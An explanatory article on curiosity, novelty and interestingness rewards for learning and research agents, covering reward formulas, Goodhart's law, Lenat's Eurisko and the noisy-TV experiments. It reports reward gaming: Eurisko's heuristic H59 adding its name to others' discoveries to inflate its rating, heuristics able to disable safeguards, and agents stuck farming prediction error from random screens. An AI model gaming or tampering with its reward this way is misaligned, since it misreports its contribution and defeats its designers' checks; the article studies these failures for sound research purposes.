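# How curiosity and novelty rewards are gamed, and what that means for automated research

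## What curiosity, novelty and interestingness rewards measure

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that brought high rewards. The reward usually marks success at a task, such as winning a game. Since about 1990, researchers have also given agents intrinsic rewards, which rise when the agent meets something new, surprising or informative. The system computes these rewards from its own experience or beliefs. A curiosity reward is an intrinsic reward for meeting things the agent predicts badly or learns from. A novelty reward is higher for states, behaviours or ideas unlike those the agent has already met.

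Designers have since extended the idea from mazes and video games to research agents, systems built on large language models that propose hypotheses, run experiments and decide what to try next. They hope an agent rewarded for novelty will make discoveries. But nobody knows how to compute a discovery's value in advance, so every such reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want.

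### Why reward novelty at all

In many tasks success is rare and comes late. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the examples of a maze that pays only at the exit and a robot arm that must complete a long sequence of actions before any reward arrives. An agent that tries actions at random in such a place learns almost nothing, because nearly everything it tries earns the same zero. Research is a harsher case of the same problem. Most experiments lead nowhere, and the worth of the others may take years to show. The usual remedy is to add a second reward that can arrive at every step:

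r = r_outside + β · r_intrinsic

Here r is the total reward that the agent learns to maximise, r_outside is the reward for the task itself (papers call it extrinsic), and r_intrinsic is the reward for novelty or learning. The designer sets β, which determines how much r_intrinsic counts relative to r_outside. If β is zero, the agent ignores novelty. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out that an agent with a novelty reward and no outside reward goes looking for novel experiences.

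Even a plentiful outside reward can steer learning in the wrong direction. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes a simulated two-legged robot that should learn to walk. A reward for distance favours the robot that falls the farthest, and falling far is probably not a step towards walking. With a novelty reward, the robot is rewarded for each new way of falling until it runs out of them, and then it has to stay upright to do anything new. Lehman and Stanley call such unpromising intermediate forms stepping stones, and they explicitly propose novelty as a proxy for them.

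Schmidhuber (2008) acknowledges in *Driven by Compression Progress* that the approach assumes a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and that it ignores the possibility that curiosity does harm. An agent with limited resources can also do worse by being curious about the wrong things. Which wrong things it pursues depends on the formula for r_intrinsic.

### Six rewards and three experiments

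Suppose a research agent can choose among three experiments and repeat each as often as it likes. In the alloy experiment, it heats a bar of a new alloy to 600 °C and records whether the bar cracks. Bars of this alloy either always crack at that temperature or never do, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely. In the noise experiment, it prints twenty binary digits from an electronic noise source. It already knows that each digit is a fair toss between 0 and 1, so there is nothing left to learn. In the tin experiment, it melts pure tin, which it already knows melts at about 232 °C. A sensible metallurgist would run the alloy experiment once and skip the other two, because a single run shows whether the alloy cracks. The set-up adapts an example of Schmidhuber's, in which an agent with a camera either stays in the dark or faces a screen of white noise, and learns nothing from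 either view.

The simplest novelty reward is a visit count:

r_intrinsic = 1 / √N

The reward is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in a situation, including the current visit. The first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) gives a statistical reason for the square root, which is that uncertainty about a situation shrinks at that rate as visits accumulate. The reward doesn't depend on what happens during a visit, so the agent favours whichever experiment it has run least and ends up rotating through alloy, noise and tin. If the designer counts results instead of experiments, the agent favours noise, because twenty binary digits can form more than a million strings and nearly every printout is new. Agents with cameras have the same problem,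 because they almost never receive exactly the same image twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replace N with a pseudo-count, which estimates how familiar an image is from how much a statistical model's probability for it rises after one more sighting.

A reward for prediction error pays the agent for being wrong:

r_intrinsic = (actual result − predicted result)²

If a crack is coded as 1 and an intact bar as 0, the agent's best prediction at even odds is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 whether or not the bar cracks. The random digits also give 0.25 on average, and tin gives zero. The alloy and the noise therefore earn the same average reward at first. After one run, the agent can predict the alloy perfectly and gets no more reward for testing it, but the noise keeps giving an average of 0.25 per printout. With β at 0.1, forty printouts add as much on average as an outside reward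 of 1.

More data would remove the agent's uncertainty about the alloy (epistemic uncertainty) but not its uncertainty about the next random digit (aleatoric uncertainty). Raw prediction error includes both, which is why, in a well-known example, an agent stops in front of a television showing random images. The earliest curious agents, from 1990, used this error as their reward, on what Schmidhuber later called the optimistic assumption that a predictor will improve wherever its error is high.

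The repair that followed in 1991 was to pay for learning progress, meaning the improvement in the predictions:

r_intrinsic = error before − error after

Both errors are measured on the same kind of event, one before the agent updates its model and one after. The reward for the alloy is 0.25 on the first run and zero afterwards, and the reward for noise and tin is always zero, so the agent behaves like the metallurgist. People may work in a similar way. *Causality in the human niche* cites evidence that the speed at which uncertainty falls motivates people more than the uncertainty itself. Schmidhuber also describes the reward in terms of data compression. Newton's law of gravity lets an observer store many observations of falling apples in fewer bits, and the reward is the number of bits saved. What counts as learnable depends on the agent, however. The digits of π look random to a simple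 statistical learner, though a very short program generates all of them.

Information gain needs an agent that keeps explicit hypotheses and attaches a probability to each. The reward is the distance that a result moves those probabilities, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

r_intrinsic = Σ p_after · log₂(p_after / p_before)

The sum runs over the hypotheses. The alloy test takes one hypothesis from 0.5 to 1 and the other from 0.5 to 0, which gives 1 × log₂(1/0.5), or one bit. The noise experiment gives zero bits because, although any given printout had a chance of about one in a million, it changes no belief about how the noise source works. Bayesian surprise is the distance after a particular result, and information gain is the average of that distance over the results the agent expects, calculated before it chooses an experiment. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas,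 Piękos and colleagues, 2026) sketches a research agent of this type studying a new material. The agent holds rival hypotheses, predicts what each candidate experiment would show under each of them, and runs the most informative one. For complex models, exact information gain is often infeasible to compute.

Lehman and Stanley's method, novelty search, measures distance from what the agent has already seen:

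r_intrinsic = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the new result and the μᵢ are its k nearest neighbours among the earlier ones. Repeated alloy and tin runs give a distance of zero. Two random strings differ in ten of their twenty digits on average, so noise keeps scoring well. These scores depend on the choice of dist. If the designer describes each printout only by its share of ones, the printouts bunch around one half and most of the apparent novelty disappears. Lehman and Stanley insist that the designer must fit the measure to the domain, and in research the right description of a result is far from obvious. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) add in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* that such rewards push an agent towards rarely visited regions even where it can already predict what will happen.

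All five formulas ignore what the results mean. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, build this into their definition: an intrinsic measure compares pieces of information by their mathematical structure alone. The alloy experiment pays the same whether the alloy is for turbine blades or for paperweights. A judge's score brings meaning back in:

r_intrinsic = J(x)

J is the interestingness rating that a person or a language model gives to a description x, a judgement of whether something is worth pursuing further. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model for this rating because an agent that follows learning progress can get stuck rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations, all of them learnable. A competent judge would rank the alloy experiment first, but the formula doesn't guarantee that, so the ranking depends entirely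 on how reliable the judge is.

Prediction error, learning progress and information gain reward what is new to the agent, even if science already knows it. An agent earns no reward for measuring tin's melting point if it already knows the value, but it would earn one if it didn't, even though the answer is in any handbook. For a research agent, novelty to science is often what matters.

### Gaming, degeneration and honest failure

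An agent that keeps printing noise to collect prediction error is gaming its reward, meaning it raises the reward without producing what the designer meant the reward to measure. "Gaming" doesn't imply intent here. The agent need not have any notion of the designer's purpose, because training strengthens whatever behavior led to reward.

Degeneration is slower. As the search goes on, the reward gradually loses its meaning, until the agent earns it for trivial, random or repeated findings. Suppose an agent is rewarded for learning progress and has finished with 600 °C. It can test 601 °C, then 602 °C, then a bar one millimetre longer. The first few temperatures were well worth testing, and every run teaches the agent something in a narrow sense, so it keeps earning reward after it has run out of good questions, without ever having found a trick. Novelty search carries the same risk. Physics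 and the robot's own body limit the ways a two-legged robot can fall, but a space without such limits always contains another trivial variant. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports from experience that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains".

An honest search can also find nothing useful. An agent may test fifty promising alloys, under a reward that tracks exactly what its designers care about, and find that all fifty crack. To distinguish this honest failure from gaming and from a degenerating reward, someone has to compare the reward with an independent check on the results, because gaming and degeneration both look like success in the reward log. When an agent games its reward, the two diverge as soon as it finds the exploit. When a reward degenerates, they agree early in the run and diverge later. In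 an honest failure they agree throughout, because the agent was rewarded for learning that the alloys crack, and it did learn that.

### Goodhart's law and the value of research

The general principle is older than most of this work. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities.

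Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally, since some proxies stay useful under a good deal of optimisation pressure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure ever higher does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. Their result depends on the errors in the measure. If each candidate's score is its true merit plus an error, the highest scores come from great merit, a great error, or some of both. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme merit, errors account for most of the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which extreme merit is more common than extreme error and optimisation stays useful. Those earlier proofs mostly assumed that errors are independent of merit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in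 *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop that assumption and find that the nature of the effect stays the same where extremes of both merit and error are rare. A novelty score that noise can easily push very high seems likely to show the weak or strong form.

All of this assumes a goal separate from the measure. In research, that goal is to contribute to knowledge or practical use, and people understand that contribution in several ways.

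Truth is the easiest part of a discovery to check, since another laboratory can repeat the experiment. It is also the least selective criterion, because a table of melting points to the tenth decimal place could be entirely correct without being important. Importance depends more on how much else a result explains. Schmidhuber tries to quantify it by reserving the word "discovery" for an unusually large gain in compression. Others would emphasise understanding. According to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze welcomed mathematicians' *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) by saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. By that standard, a correct proof is not enough if nobody can follow it.

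Usefulness is also different, since the alloy result might save one manufacturer a great deal of money and explain nothing. Keller and colleagues apply a similar standard to agents in general, valuing experience as far as it supports a model that predicts the outcomes of actions and guides later behaviour. Influence on later work can differ from all of these, since a mistaken paper may shape a field for years. Influence is probably the closest to what Lehman and Stanley mean by a stepping stone, but it shows only long after the experiment, and that delay led designers to reward novelty in the first place.

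## Eurisko: a heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries

Eurisko was a program of the early 1980s that looked for new ideas in mathematics, circuit design, games and several other subjects. It followed rules of thumb and rated each one by how useful it had been. One rule got a rating close to the maximum by adding its own name to discoveries that other rules had made. Eurisko didn't use reinforcement learning, but its ratings worked much like the rewards in later systems, because they influenced what the program did next.

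### From AM to Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, an earlier program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) treated mathematical research as a search that heuristics could guide. Each heuristic was a rule of thumb with an "if" part and a "then" part. AM started with concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics. Some proposed things to investigate, and others judged whether a new concept was interesting enough to develop.

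Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explains how AM's heuristics led it to prime numbers. Under one heuristic, if some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM defined the overlap as a new concept. AM found that some factorisations of numbers were pairs, made a concept of those, and looked at which numbers factored that way. A prime such as 7 factors only into the pair 1 and 7. Under a second heuristic, AM tried an operation on an interesting subset of its usual inputs. When AM added only primes, the results appeared to be exactly the even numbers, and it proposed a form of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Interestingness passed along these links from one concept to the next. According to Haase, AM could favour ideas built on a concept only by declaring the concept itself interesting.

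AM eventually stalled. Lenat attributed this to its inability to find new heuristics for the subjects it had opened up, and he designed Eurisko to find them. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) describes Eurisko's cycle. The program collected examples of a new concept, looked for patterns, tested conjectures about them, and defined further concepts that made the best conjectures shorter to state. Occasionally it turned its experience into a new heuristic, which AM could not do.

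### How Eurisko rated its own ideas

Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program kept each concept in a unit, a record with named fields called slots. The unit for a type of weapon, for example, had slots for the damage the weapon did, the person or heuristic that created the unit, and when it was created. Heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could examine, copy and alter another just as it would a mathematical concept. Each subject had an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority. Eurisko chose a subject, took the top task from its agenda, and ran the heuristics that seemed relevant.

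Eurisko's criteria for interestingness depended on the subject. A new circuit could be interesting if it did a known job in less space or with less power, even if it was slightly worse in other ways. For newly invented games, Lenat's criteria included a surprise ending. In about 500 hours on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and classified 200 of them as interesting, and Lenat reports that human inspection later confirmed this.

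Units also had a Worth between 0 and 1000, which changed with their record. Energy guns, a weapon in a war game that Eurisko studied, started at 500. Their Worth fell to 100 after simulated battles in which ships with enough armour proved immune to them and the ships carrying them kept losing. A separate slot, MyWorth, rated how useful a unit had been to Eurisko itself. The MyWorth of energy guns dropped from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little.

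*Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981) includes a log of a run that shows how such numbers affected the search. Each task has a priority, and most also list the heuristics that get credit for it. For example, the task of finding examples of prime numbers has priority 825 and credits heuristic H7. When heuristic H1 proposes a task, H1's code sets the priority to the average of H1's Worth and the Worth of the concept involved, so a higher Worth for H1 moves its proposals up the agenda. Heuristic H2 looks up which units get credit for newly created units, picks out those that have mostly led to garbage, and deletes any of them whose Worth has fallen to 175 or below.

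### How H59 reached 999

H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko created for itself, and its Worth quickly reached 999. Lenat recalls being excited, but at first he couldn't understand what made H59 so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat doesn't give the formula for credit, but an invented example shows how the trick can raise a heuristic's Worth. Suppose H59 and three ordinary heuristics, A, B and C, all start with a Worth of 500. When a conjecture scores 800 or more, every heuristic listed as a discoverer gains 100 points, up to a limit of 999. When a conjecture scores below 300, each loses 50.

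| Conjecture | Score | Actual discoverer | Discoverers on record | A | B | C | H59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 850 | A | A, H59 | 600 | 500 | 500 | 600 |
| 2 | 200 | B | B | 600 | 450 | 500 | 600 |
| 3 | 900 | C | C, H59 | 600 | 450 | 600 | 700 |
| 4 | 820 | B | B, H59 | 600 | 550 | 600 | 800 |
| 5 | 250 | A | A | 550 | 550 | 600 | 800 |
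| 6 | 880 | C | C, H59 | 550 | 550 | 700 | 900 |
| 7 | 900 | A | A, H59 | 650 | 550 | 700 | 999 |

H59 gains 499 points, while the three heuristics that produced the conjectures gain 400 combined. H59 shares in all five successes and neither of the two failures because it adds its name to a conjecture only after the conjecture has been scored.

A high rating then makes further credit easier to get. By H1's averaging rule, a task that H59 proposed on a concept worth 500 would get a priority of about 750, while the same task from B would get 525. When H1 makes a conjecture, a quarter of the conjecture's score comes from H1's own Worth, so a heuristic that worked the same way with an inflated rating would produce conjectures with inflated scores. Success could also lead to copies, because one of Eurisko's heuristics recommended generalising any operator with a long record of success. A generalised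 H59 might put its name on even more conjectures. Lenat doesn't mention any copies of H59, so he may have caught it before this happened.

H59 could edit the record that Eurisko used to calculate H59's Worth, so a different formula applied to the same false record would have been no safer. Worth was a reasonable measure of merit, since a heuristic that often takes part in good discoveries probably does deserve more use. In the previous section's noise experiment, by contrast, the agent measured its prediction errors correctly, but the formula rewarded noise. AI safety researchers now often call editing the record in this way reward tampering. A later section describes a related case, in which an idea generator got its judge to supply the idea.

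Lenat could in principle have ignored the record and measured each heuristic's contribution by switching it off and counting the good conjectures that disappeared. In the ledger, removing C loses two good conjectures and removing H59 loses none. But this test needs a separate run for every heuristic, and Eurisko spent 1,300 hours of computing time on one war game.

### Why safeguards were hard to build

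Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, including any safeguard he added. Eurisko made many new heuristics by altering old ones, and if an alteration happened to disable a check for false signatures, the resulting heuristic could receive false credit and rise in the ratings.

The 1981 log shows that some of Eurisko's heuristics varied ratings as they would any other value. In one task, Eurisko set out to make a more specialised version of a unit called Abbrev and randomly chose to change Worth, the slot that held its rating. It changed the value from 300 to 26. It later did the same to the unit that defined Worth itself, changing its rating from 300 to 272.

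Eurisko could also damage the system it ran on. Lenat had it study Lisp, the language he had written it in, and it discovered atoms, a class of basic Lisp objects. It could then overwrite the atoms' internal data and destroy its own working environment, which Lenat also found hard to prevent.

Lenat eventually solved the H59 problem by adding a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. He doesn't list what it contained, but to stop H59, it would at least have had to control what could write to the record of discoverers. This went against a principle of Eurisko's design, since he had argued that ordinary rules didn't need to be separated from rules about rules. Eurisko may have lost little in practice. Lenat had originally hoped it would improve its own control code, but its attempts had always produced bugs.

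Protecting the record makes it harder for a heuristic to add its name to a discovery it didn't make, but it doesn't measure how much each discoverer contributed. A heuristic could still make a trivial change to another heuristic's promising conjecture and collect credit for the new version without falsifying the record.

### A heuristic that removed itself

Lenat describes a second bug, which he considered even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics are terrible and should be removed. Because this heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to remove, the removals stopped.

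The condemnation had some basis. Lenat's early attempts to mutate good heuristics almost always produced useless ones, and in the 1981 log Eurisko rates more than four-fifths of H1's specialisations as trash. But the work on mathematics also produced 11 new heuristics that Lenat considered valuable. Only the order of deletion prevented a complete purge, which would have removed those too.

This heuristic overgeneralized from a poor success rate. Unlike H59, it wasn't gaming anything as far as Lenat's account shows, since he doesn't mention it earning credit for condemning other heuristics. Protecting the credit record would not have stopped it, because deleting bad units was a normal part of Eurisko's work.

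### The dispute over AM and Eurisko

The evidence for both bugs is Lenat's own account. He describes H59 in one paragraph of a 38-page paper, without giving its code, a date or a list of the conjectures it took credit for, and he doesn't explain which change produced it. The 1981 log makes the story more plausible because it shows that Eurisko kept lists of credited heuristics and used them to decide what to delete. But the numbered heuristics in the log's first hundred or so tasks are H1 to H12 and their variants, so the log isn't a record of the episode.

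Critics made a similar complaint about AM. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as an example of large, impressive-looking work whose techniques remain obscure, and argued that such work gives later researchers little to build on. Haase, who rebuilt parts of both AM and Eurisko, thought their criticisms were careful.

Lenat's own analysis raises the question of who deserves credit for AM's most impressive step, from sets to numbers. A heuristic called CANONIZE replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, so that any list of three items became three Ts. A row of three Ts can stand for the number three, but Lenat, not AM, saw this and named the new concept "Numbers". CANONIZE never worked again, because it couldn't process the kind of concept it had just produced.

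Lenat and Brown replied to Ritchie and Hanna's article in the same issue of the journal, with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They ask where the meaning of a program's discoveries lies, and they give a crucial role to how the program represents its ideas. Lenat's 1983 paper spells out the argument. AM made small changes to short pieces of Lisp code, and Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that the changed code often expressed a sensible new mathematical concept. Heuristics have no such relationship to Lisp, so the same changes usually ruined them. Lenat got better results after he divided each heuristic among dozens of small slots, where a small change was more likely to mean something. The argument supports the view that AM's results were real, but it also supports much of the critics' case, since a good part of AM's apparent creativity came from Lenat's choice of language.

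The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because researchers hadn't done the follow-up studies needed to understand it. Haase was kinder on this point, and thought it unusual in AI research that Lenat had gone back to AM's failures at all.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules. It designed fleets that won the US national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. In 1981, most of its opponents brought about 20 large ships, while Eurisko brought 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured. Lenat says it had found loopholes in the game but little that would apply to real navies. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed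 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100 and did no harm. Lenat was happy with this, since his aim was to win. H59 exploited the same kind of loophole in Eurisko's own rules for assigning credit.

Lenat also intervened throughout the Traveller runs. Each morning he removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. The journalist George Johnson writes that the creator slots in Eurisko's records all held Lenat's name at first, and that heuristics' names gradually filled more of them. Johnson takes this as evidence that Eurisko was creating concepts on its own. H59 is a reason to be cautious about such evidence, because a heuristic's name in the records didn't always mean it had done the work.

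### The recovered source code

For decades outsiders couldn't check any of this against the program, because Lenat kept Eurisko's source code private and later said he no longer had a copy. In November 2023, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* finding files for both programs in SAILDART, an archive of old Stanford computer files, where a password had protected them while Lenat was alive. Another programmer, seveno4, has published a version, *EURISKO*, that runs on Medley Interlisp, a revived form of the Lisp system Lenat used. According to White_Flame, the code ran "with almost no changes".

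Neither programmer reports having reproduced H59. Even if Lenat's account is accurate, a new run could easily fail to produce it, because Eurisko made many of its choices at random and Lenat edited its heuristics while it ran. The recovered files come from Stanford, while Lenat ran at least the Traveller work on Xerox machines, perhaps with a different version of the program. An easier test would be to write a heuristic that credits itself with every successful conjecture, add it to the recovered program, and see whether the heuristic's Worth climbs towards 999.

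## The noisy television: curious agents trapped by random images

H59 raised its rating by writing false entries in Eurisko's records. A curious agent can collect reward without learning anything even when every record is accurate, if something around it is random. The standard example is a television showing random images, which an agent rewarded for prediction error may never stop watching. This was mainly a thought experiment until 2018, when researchers from OpenAI, Berkeley and Edinburgh put a television in a simulated maze.

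### How the curiosity reward worked

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded their agents for failing to predict the consequences of their own actions. One network turns each screen into a shorter list of numbers, called features. A second network looks at the current screen and the agent's action and predicts the features of the next screen. The reward is the squared distance between the prediction and what actually appears:

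r_intrinsic = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_t+1)‖²

Here x_t is the current screen, a_t is the action, f is the predicting network and φ(x_t+1) are the features of the next screen. The network keeps training on whatever the agent sees, so the agent gets less reward each time it returns to the same place.

The features matter because a network that predicts raw pixels can make most of its errors on small, irrelevant details. Agents that predicted pixels did badly in every environment. Burda and colleagues got good results with features from an untrained network with random weights. They also tried inverse dynamics features, which come from a network trained to infer from two successive screens which action the agent took between them. These features should capture what the agent can affect and leave out the rest, such as clouds drifting in the background.

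"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" tested curiosity in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. In the main tests, the agents never received the game's score. The study also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive. Without that signal, losing only sent the agent back to the start, which it could already predict, so it earned very little reward for losing.

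The curious agents did surprisingly well. They outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when using inverse dynamics features, and in 70% when using random features. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator reached a limit and began cycling through random background colours.

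Beating random play is an easy test, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in games because designers arrange for players to keep meeting new things as they progress. Nobody has arranged a laboratory this way, so the Atari results are weak evidence that the same reward would lead a research agent to discoveries.

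### The television in the maze

The television experiment used a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. It received an outside reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

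The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. According to Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*, the agent found the television and started flipping through the channels. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares such an agent to a gambler at a slot machine. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently with enough training. Quartz's headline therefore slightly overstates the result. These agents still received a reward for reaching the goal, and an agent with only curiosity would have had less reason to leave the television.

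Burda and colleagues point out that when the agent is the source of the randomness, "it can reward itself without making any actual progress". The remote control also explains why inverse dynamics features gave so little protection. To infer that the agent pressed the button, the network has to detect that the picture changed, so it encodes the picture as something the agent controls.

### What a thousand steps pay

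Suppose an agent is rewarded for surprise, and a screen shows it one of four images at random. The agent already knows that each image has a probability of 1/4. The surprise of an event is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent gave it, so the agent gets a reward of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits for every image, no matter how many it has already seen.

A corridor elsewhere in the maze always looks the same, but the agent has to discover this. It starts as if it had seen each of four possible views once, then counts how often it sees each one. After n visits, it gives the true view a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4). The reward is 2 bits on the first visit, log₂(5/2) ≈ 1.32 bits on the second, and 1 bit on the third.

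A learning-progress reward is instead the drop in surprise after each update. The first visit to the corridor lowers the surprise from 2 bits to 1.32, so the reward is 0.68.

| Visit | Surprise, screen | Surprise, corridor | Progress, screen | Progress, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 |
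| Total for 1,000 visits | 2,000 | 27.3 | 0 | 2.0 |

If the agent is rewarded for surprise, 1,000 steps at the screen yield about 73 times as much reward as 1,000 steps in the corridor. If it is rewarded for learning progress instead, the screen yields nothing, and the corridor yields about 2 bits in total, which equals the agent's initial uncertainty about the view. More than half of that comes in the first three visits, and by the hundredth visit the agent has almost no reason to stay in either place.

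### Traps that nobody built

Burda and colleagues built the television because they hadn't seen the problem in their games. Later that year, an overlapping team saw it in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a dungeon of connected rooms (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*). Their version sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. The curious agent went back and forth between two rooms. Near the doorway, it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it through, so its prediction error stayed high. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with the team's new reward averaged 8,152. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) reports that the exploration of a later curious agent, BYOL-Explore, stalled immediately in the same game when actions repeated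 at random and curiosity was its only reward.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, found another natural trap in Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through a maze, robs banks and drops dynamite. Whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks move to random places. A curious agent kept leaving and re-entering the maze, dropping dynamite as it went, because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

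Mavor-Parker and colleagues argue that random action repeats can't trap an agent the way a television can, because the repeats happen whatever the agent does. The doorway in Montezuma's Revenge is a counterexample. The agent couldn't choose when an action would repeat, but it could stand where a repeat made the most difference to what it saw next.

Prediction errors can also be permanent for reasons other than randomness. Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong: the network has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the network lacks information or is too simple, or training has failed to find a good solution. Only the first is a reason to explore. An agent could therefore get stuck watching a machine with no randomness if the machine is too complicated for its network to learn.

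Their new reward, random network distillation, is the error on a prediction problem that has exactly one right answer for each screen. One network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to reproduce its output for the current screen, so the error should be large only for unfamiliar screens. This got the agent out of the doorway, because both rooms soon became familiar. But static produces a new screen every time. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues added a television that the agent could switch on, random network distillation failed in their grid mazes and in Super Mario Bros. It is really a novelty reward, with the same weakness as the count of results in the earlier noise experiment.

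### Rewarding improvement

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposed the learning-progress reward to solve this problem long before these experiments. His design added a second network, the confidence module, which learned the usual size of the first network's errors in each situation. The agent's reward was the change in this estimate after each new observation.

In a small simulated world with 100 states, some random and some regular, the prediction error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Schmidhuber compared the method only with random exploration, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement instead of error. Burda and colleagues explain that later researchers often went back to raw error because measures of improvement required a lot of computation and were hard to scale.

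It is also easy to measure improvement badly. Suppose the agent in the earlier example has to estimate the screen's odds by counting, as it did for the corridor. The first image is a cat. The agent raises its probability for the cat from 1/4 to 2/5, and its surprise at that cat falls from 2 bits to 1.32. If it tests the updated model on the same cat, it earns 0.68 bits, exactly as much as on its first visit to the corridor. But its predictions have become slightly worse. It now gives each of the other three images a probability of only 1/5, so its average surprise at the next image is 2.07 bits, up from 2.

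If the agent always tests itself on the image it has just seen, then 1,000 images, 250 of each kind, yield about 24 bits of false progress, twelve times what the corridor yields. If it averages over all four images, the total is zero. A learning-progress reward therefore excludes noise only if the agent compares expected errors, which it has to estimate from many observations.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) test the simpler version, in which the agent measures its error on a single observation before and after one training step. The agent's world was a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. They scored each method by how badly its network predicted the left half after 35,000 steps, so lower scores are better.

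An agent rewarded for raw prediction error had almost stopped visiting the learnable left half by step 15,000 and finished with an error of 7.11, no better than an untrained network. The one-step improvement reward did much better, at 2.94, but a random walk did better still, at 2.35. Bhaskara and Wang had set all negative rewards to zero, so chance losses on the noise couldn't cancel chance gains. The random walk also had an advantage because the grid had no walls and the agent started right beside the learnable half. It would probably have done much worse in a real maze.

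### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept the prediction error and tried to remove the part that comes from randomness. Their network makes two predictions about the next screen, what it will look like and how much it will vary:

r_intrinsic = ‖actual − predicted‖² − η · predicted variance

The designer sets η, which determines how much of the predicted variance to subtract. For the random digits in the earlier noise experiment, the true variance equals the average squared error of 0.25. With η at 1, the average reward is therefore zero once the network has learned the variance.

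Training has to keep the network from overstating the variance, because otherwise the agent could lose its reward for everything. During training, the network's penalty is its squared error divided by the predicted variance, plus λ times the logarithm of that variance. Predicting a higher variance reduces the first term but increases the second, so it lowers the total penalty only where the errors stay large. The setting λ controls the size of that increase.

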